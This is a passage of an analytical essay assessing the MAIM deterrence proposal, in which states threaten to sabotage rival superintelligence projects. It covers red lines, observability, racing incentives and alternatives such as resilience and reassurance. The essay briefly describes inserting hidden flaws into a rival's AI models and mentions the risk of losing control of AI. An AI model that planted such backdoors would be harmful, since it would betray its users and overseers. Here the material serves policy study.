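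A few well-aimed attacks could therefore have interrupted some of these developers, but keeping them stopped would have been much harder. By the same estimates, the five best-resourced developers have less than half of the world's AI computing power, which leaves a great deal that a determined government could reassign to them. Developers already move capacity quickly. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1. Concentrated ownership makes such transfers easier, because five companies held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

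The attacker would also have to pick the right building. Epoch AI warns in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that one data centre may handle many jobs at once, so its size does not reveal where a particular model is being trained. An intelligence recursion might be even harder to locate. Hendrycks and colleagues picture 10,000 copies of an AI researcher at work, and it would probably be easier to spread those copies across different sites than to split up a single training run. The 2026 figures therefore support both the defenders' claim that a handful of attacks could cause a serious delay and Mazarr's claim that stopping a project for good could take very many.

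### When to attack

Even a government with a reliable weapon has to decide when to use it. Abecassis, like Wildeford and Delaney, worries about "salami slicing", in which a rival advances in steps so small that none seems to justify a response. AI is well suited to this because models become more helpful to AI researchers gradually, and a model built for ordinary programming also becomes better at AI research. A foreign government has to judge a new model's capabilities from a distance, when even the developers cannot fully predict them and can improve them considerably after training.

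Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different speeds in different fields. He thinks this makes a sudden bid for dominance unlikely, so there may never be a moment that calls for an attack. If a decisive advantage builds up anyway, gradual progress would make it harder to notice in time.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch but may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts and to be spread across many laboratories. More intensive spying would bring its own dangers, because the target cannot easily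 tell whether a spy wants to monitor its work or steal it.

Arnold describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's AI work. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack what it took for a superintelligence project. Or it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing. Both mistakes weaken deterrence. A developer that might be attacked for building a cloud service gains little safety from restraint, and one that can hide its progress has less reason to fear an attack.

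Hendrycks and colleagues hope inspections will help, and suggest that a state can demand them by threatening a maiming attack. Abecassis objects that this is circular. A state is supposed to win transparency by threatening to attack if its rival crosses a red line, but it needs that transparency to tell whether the rival has crossed the line. He thinks the state could avoid this problem only by threatening other things the rival values, which he likens to blackmail and considers unprecedented.

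A state has two partial ways out of this circle. It can get a first, rough picture through espionage, and it could make the refusal of inspections its red line, since it can see a refusal without inspectors. But that red line again raises doubt about whether the state would attack, because a refusal is weak evidence of danger and acting on it would be a large risk. As for espionage, Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, although leading Chinese firms reveal a good deal by publishing their models.

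### Recursion as the red line

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a usable red line, the intelligence recursion, and that disrupting a recursion would clearly be warranted. Abecassis fears that a recursion could be over before anyone reacted. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years between its start and superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to attack.

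An attacker could use only the part of that time left after it detects the recursion. Suppose a recursion takes six months and the attacker's spies need three to recognise it. Their government then has three months to believe them, choose a target and act, and it would have to follow any attack that only causes a delay with another.

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. They point out that laws using vague words such as "reasonable" still constrain people, whereas tax law, which is written to be exact, is fragile. They accept that a threshold like "AGI" would be too empty to be useful. They propose starting with a somewhat ambiguous line and having governments clarify it through continuing talks as particular developments arise.

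Ambiguity probably helps against a cautious rival, which will stay well clear of a line it cannot see. It helps less against a rival that expects enormous gains from going a little further each month. The comparison with law also leaves out the courts, which decide afterwards what was reasonable. Rival governments would have no such judge, so they would have to rely mostly on talks. Talks could be useful even between enemies, provided each side believed what the other told it.

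Recent progress suggests how the line might look in practice. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents had completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The results were very uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents failed about three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models, and that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

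A recursion requires fully autonomous research, so this does not yet qualify, but it is hard to say which later figure would. At 70% or 90%, people would still be doing some of the work, and even at 100% they might be choosing the tasks. A rival government watching the figure rise could find that an attack was never clearly more justified than it had been the month before.

The same figures are weak evidence that states can observe rival AI projects, since Chinese analysts could read them on OpenAI's website within weeks. But this disclosure is voluntary, and a company that feared sabotage could end it.

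### Earlier red lines

Abecassis would prefer to draw the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. States could monitor these more easily and stop dangerous AI before anyone came close to building it, though this would delay some of AI's benefits. Epoch AI's work supports the claim about monitoring, since it shows that a private group can estimate a data centre's size from its cooling equipment. Epoch also expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, so rivals would have years of notice before it crossed a hypothetical limit of 2,000 megawatts.

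An earlier line could raise *s*, because an unfinished data centre may be easier to put out of action for a long time. But it lowers *p*, because a building site is weaker evidence of a coming bid for dominance than a recursion is. The attacker would also find it harder to justify bombing what looks like ordinary commercial construction. The line would need regular revision too, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier lines, though they expect states to need inspections and other forms of verification to enforce them.

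### Silence so far

In April 2025, Abecassis asked why nobody was yet seeing threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop AI progress. Mazarr has since written that neither the United States nor China seems to be thinking in MAIM's terms. Neither government appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects, even though AI now does more of AI research.

Leaders may have made no public threats because they think the danger is still remote, or because they have delivered warnings in private. Covert sabotage could also be under way already, and its victims might be blaming faulty chips. So the lack of public threats cannot show that governments are unwilling to act. It is stronger evidence against the claim that deterrence is already working, because Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to attack "must be common knowledge".

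## Would a rival who believes the threat hold back?

Suppose that each side's readiness to attack did become common knowledge. A government that fully expected sabotage might still pursue superintelligence if it thought the project could survive or the prize was worth the gamble. As a second illustration, suppose that it races if

(1 − *q* × *s*) × *G* > *B* + *q* × *h*

where the letters stand for the racing government's own estimates:

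- *q* is the chance that a rival attacks;
- *s* is the chance that the attack stops the project;
- *G* is the gain from success;
- *B* is the value of holding back;
- *h* is the further damage an attack would do, for example to other industries.

The left side is the expected gain from racing, and the right side is what the government gives up by racing plus the further damage it expects. The table again uses invented numbers, with *G* fixed at 100, *B* at 60 and *h* at 10.

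| *q* | *s* | Expected gain | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 60 | 68 | stop |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 90 | 62 | race |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 92 | 68 | race |

In the second row the government doubts that anyone will attack, and in the third it expects an attack but thinks sabotage rarely works. Either belief is enough to make deterrence fail. With these values, an attack that works half the time deters a government only if it thinks the attack is at least two-thirds likely. An attack that works less than three times in ten doesn't deter even a government that is certain it will come.

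### What a state gains by stopping

Rehman and colleagues doubted that even a credible threat would deter a state, because the state loses its programme whether it stops the project itself or a rival sabotages it. Holding back therefore leaves it about as badly off as being sabotaged, so *B* in the inequality is close to zero. If *B* were zero, the government in the first row would compare 60 with 8 and race.

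Critics are right that the threat of failure deters a state only if it would lose something by trying or gain something by holding back. But they probably overstate how much a state would lose by stopping. If the red line is an intelligence recursion, a state that stays short of it keeps its ordinary AI industry, which an attack on its data centres might destroy.

*B* depends even more on what the rival does in the meantime. A state that stops while its rival continues may end up subjugated, so holding back could have negative value. MAIM is supposed to prevent this by restraining both sides, but that requires each government to trust that its own threat will restrain the rival, as well as fear the rival's threat. Doubts about credibility therefore weaken MAIM by lowering both *q* and *B*.

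A state that believes the race is dangerous may still keep racing if coming second looks bad enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players deciding when to deploy AGI. The loser gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI harms both equally, whoever deployed it. That harm counts equally against deploying and waiting, so it cancels out, and even an enormous shared danger does not slow the race. Tan contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

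A maiming attack would not cancel out in this way, because it mainly hurts its target. Tan finds that either a large enough liability on the developer alone or a guaranteed share of the prize for the loser can prevent premature deployment. In the racer's inequality, the liability resembles a higher *h* and the guaranteed share resembles a higher *B*. A promise to share the benefits of superintelligence might therefore do as much to stop a racer as the threat of a more damaging attack, if the racer believed the promise.

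The inequality leaves out attitudes to risk. In his MIRI essay, Abecassis suggests that cautious leaders might give up a project that sabotage would probably ruin, even if the expected gain favoured continuing. He adds that fear of a rival's lead could instead push them into risks they would normally refuse, and that a government whose AI comes from private companies may hesitate to restrain them for fear of losing its chance to win.

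### Deterring a racer or slowing it down

In answer to the equal-costs argument, Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would still be useful even if a rival really were pursuing superintelligence at all costs. If states link their threats to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, the rival has a reason to choose safer ones. It also has to divert resources from research to protection, even if no attack ever comes. And if it hardens its project and refuses inspections and talks, the other states have ample evidence of hostile intentions and can justify stronger measures.

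Only the first of these benefits is deterrence, and it is narrower than what Hendrycks and colleagues described in the original paper, because the racer gives up one method but keeps its goal. They described a situation in which "no power dares attempt" an outright bid for monopoly. Hendrycks and Schmidt were more cautious in their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, writing that states "may be deterred from pursuing unilateral power altogether".

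Hendrycks and Khoja still conclude that MAIM deters, saying they do not believe a state would race at all costs if it expected such a robust response. But they give little argument for this beyond the response itself, and the critics question how strong that response would be. They make a better case that MAIM would slow a racing state than that it would stop one.

Even the weaker benefits require the racer to take the threat seriously, since a state wouldn't bury a data centre to protect it from an attack it didn't expect. Hardening is also ambiguous evidence of a state's intentions, because a state might harden its project either because it plans to dominate its rivals or because they have threatened to bomb it.

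### Hardening, hiding and threatening back

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States need not accept MAIM. It could instead harden its AI projects, conceal their progress and commit in advance to massive retaliation. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination on red lines and escalation ladders.

Hardening mainly lowers *s*. Suppose the government in the first row cuts *s* from 0.5 to 0.2 by burying and dispersing its computers. Its expected gain rises from 60 to 84, so it races if the work reduces that gain by less than 16. If the spending and delay reduce it by 20, the government still does better to stop. This lends some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that protection reduces competitiveness. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's post adds that rivals could threaten any attempt to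 build a large underground data centre, which would make the construction period the most dangerous time for the racer.

Technical progress may make protection cheaper. A commenter on Delaney's post calculates that if training becomes about three times as efficient every year, a model that costs a billion dollars to train would cost about $4 million five years later. A state could then train it at a secret site. But the calculation covers only training, and a recursion would also need enough computing power to run many AI researchers.

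An attacker does not always have to destroy anything. Delaney notes that China could insert hidden flaws into American models, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might then not trust those models with military work. He also mentions a far more extreme option, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could set American AI back by years. Such an attack might work despite considerable dispersal, but the threat would be among the hardest to believe.

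Concealment can lower both *q* and *s*, because a government cannot attack a project it has not found. It can also backfire if a rival that sees nothing assumes the worst and attacks early. Mazarr argues that speed can offer protection too, because a state that reaches superintelligence before an attack lands could use it to prevent the attack. A state close to superintelligence may therefore feel safer hurrying than stopping.

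A promise of massive retaliation lowers *q* and is easy to make. If it lowers *q* from 0.8 to 0.4 in the first row, the expected gain is 80 against a cost of 64, and the government races. The same commenter calls such a promise "effective hardening" and considers it plausible, though destabilising. This concession is important because MAIM's advice is to keep projects vulnerable, and inspectors can check for bunkers but not for what a government would do after an attack. The promise has a credibility problem too, since carrying it out could endanger the racer's own cities. But even a partly believed promise can work if it adds enough risk to make a hesitant attacker hold back.

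### A one-in-four chance

Delaney's December 2025 estimate of roughly 25% is the chance that three things all happen: China expects disempowerment (70%), it then attacks (60%), and the United States yields (60%). Lowering the chance of attack to 30% reduces the result to 13%, and raising it to 90% increases the result to 38%. So even someone very confident that China would attack would need to raise one of the other figures to reach even odds.

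The second figure combines very different attacks. The reader who calculated training costs puts the chance of low-level sabotage at about 95% and of direct strikes at about 20%, and expects sabotage to delay superintelligence by a few years at most. Another reader thinks 70% is too high for the first premise, because China's technology executives can always assure party leaders that they are only slightly behind.

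Delaney treats the three premises as largely independent, despite the link he sees between the last two. Multiplying is still valid, because each figure is conditional on the earlier premises being true. But changing one figure without adjusting the others can mislead. If China attacks only when it expects the United States to yield, attacks are rarer but more of them succeed. If the second figure is 30%, the third might then be 80%, giving a product of 17% instead of 13%. If China attacks more readily, it will more often meet a determined opponent. The second figure might then be 90% and the third 50%, giving about 32% instead of 38%. Adjusting the third figure narrows the range in this example, but a change that raised both figures, such as more effective sabotage, would widen it.

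The estimate has a bigger problem as a measure of deterrence, because its second premise requires an attack. If fear of China kept the United States out of the race, there would be no attack and the premise would fail, even though MAIM had worked. Delaney acknowledges that if Washington expected China to attack and expected to back down itself, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

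The 25% also includes cases in which deterrence fails and the United States gives in only after it has raced and China has attacked. Schelling called forcing an opponent to stop something it is already doing "compellence", and generally considered it harder than deterrence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the threat alone keeps the United States from racing, and that Delaney's 25% applies in all other cases. The total chance that MAIM restrains the United States is then 20% + 80% × 25%, or 40%. That is probably too high, since a government that races despite the threat is likely to be determined.

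Delaney also thinks Washington's response would depend on what China did with its own AI. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself, the United States would probably escalate. It would be more willing to negotiate if China accepted limits too.

### Restraint and resilience

Some researchers would rather reduce the reasons for an attack than make the threat more believable. Under Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind and, above all, make its AI infrastructure and wider society more resilient. It would disperse, conceal and defend its data centres, nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and Khoja advise. Mazarr thinks MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on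 neither side being able to disarm the other.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a related proposal that the United States strengthen its AI industry against disruption and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster however the race goes, without trying to win it or slow it down.

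Resilience makes a rival's lead less frightening, so it gives a state less reason to attack and raises *B*. But it also lowers *s*, which makes racing safer. This trade-off is good if superintelligence arrives gradually, as Mazarr expects. If a recursion produced a decisive advantage within months, the leader's resilience could leave the trailing state no way to respond short of a major war. Mazarr's plan also has an internal tension, because the United States would want excellent intelligence about Chinese AI while hiding its own AI, and China could reason the same way.

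Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive advantage. Like the threat to attack rival AI projects, this promise may not be credible. A decisive advantage could free the United States from the penalties that now encourage it to keep its word, and it could also change what American leaders want.

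In one game-theoretic model, the United States signals restraint, and a rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival does not, the United States gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Spending money in advance does not make the promise of restraint credible, because an aggressive United States would also pay to avoid a war now and dominate later. In the basic version of the model, a penalty for breaking the promise restrains an aggressive government only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination, which could be enormous. One speculative idea is to keep many American AI chips in a country outside American control, whose government could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

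Reassurance is easier if the rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether the United States would abuse it. Modest measures could then be enough to prevent an attack. If attacking carries an expected loss of 12 for the attacker and works half the time, as in the earlier example, lowering the perceived chance of subjugation from 30% to 20% would be enough. Patell and Guest criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for saying that states cannot trust one another but not considering whether a state could cultivate trust. The criticism is fair, but even complete trust in American intentions would not remove the fear that the United States might lose control of its AI.

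Hendrycks and Khoja had already argued, in response to proposals based on cooperation, that wary rivals will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. They also think states will not hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, which deterrence could supply.

This is a serious objection to any agreement that relies on promises to halt. It is weaker against Mazarr or Frelinger and Mueller, who do not ask anyone to halt. States could also enforce an agreement without sabotage. Patell and Guest mention the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But sanctions would probably not stop a state that thought it was months away from a decisive advantage, so an agreement on superintelligence might well need to be backed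 by the threat of attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats to lead to agreements, but an agreement would also make the threat of attack easier to believe. Inspectors could report a breach, the parties would already have agreed on what counted as one, and the attacker could say it was enforcing a promise its rival had made. A government that would not bomb a rival's data centre today might be more willing to bomb one that violated a treaty.
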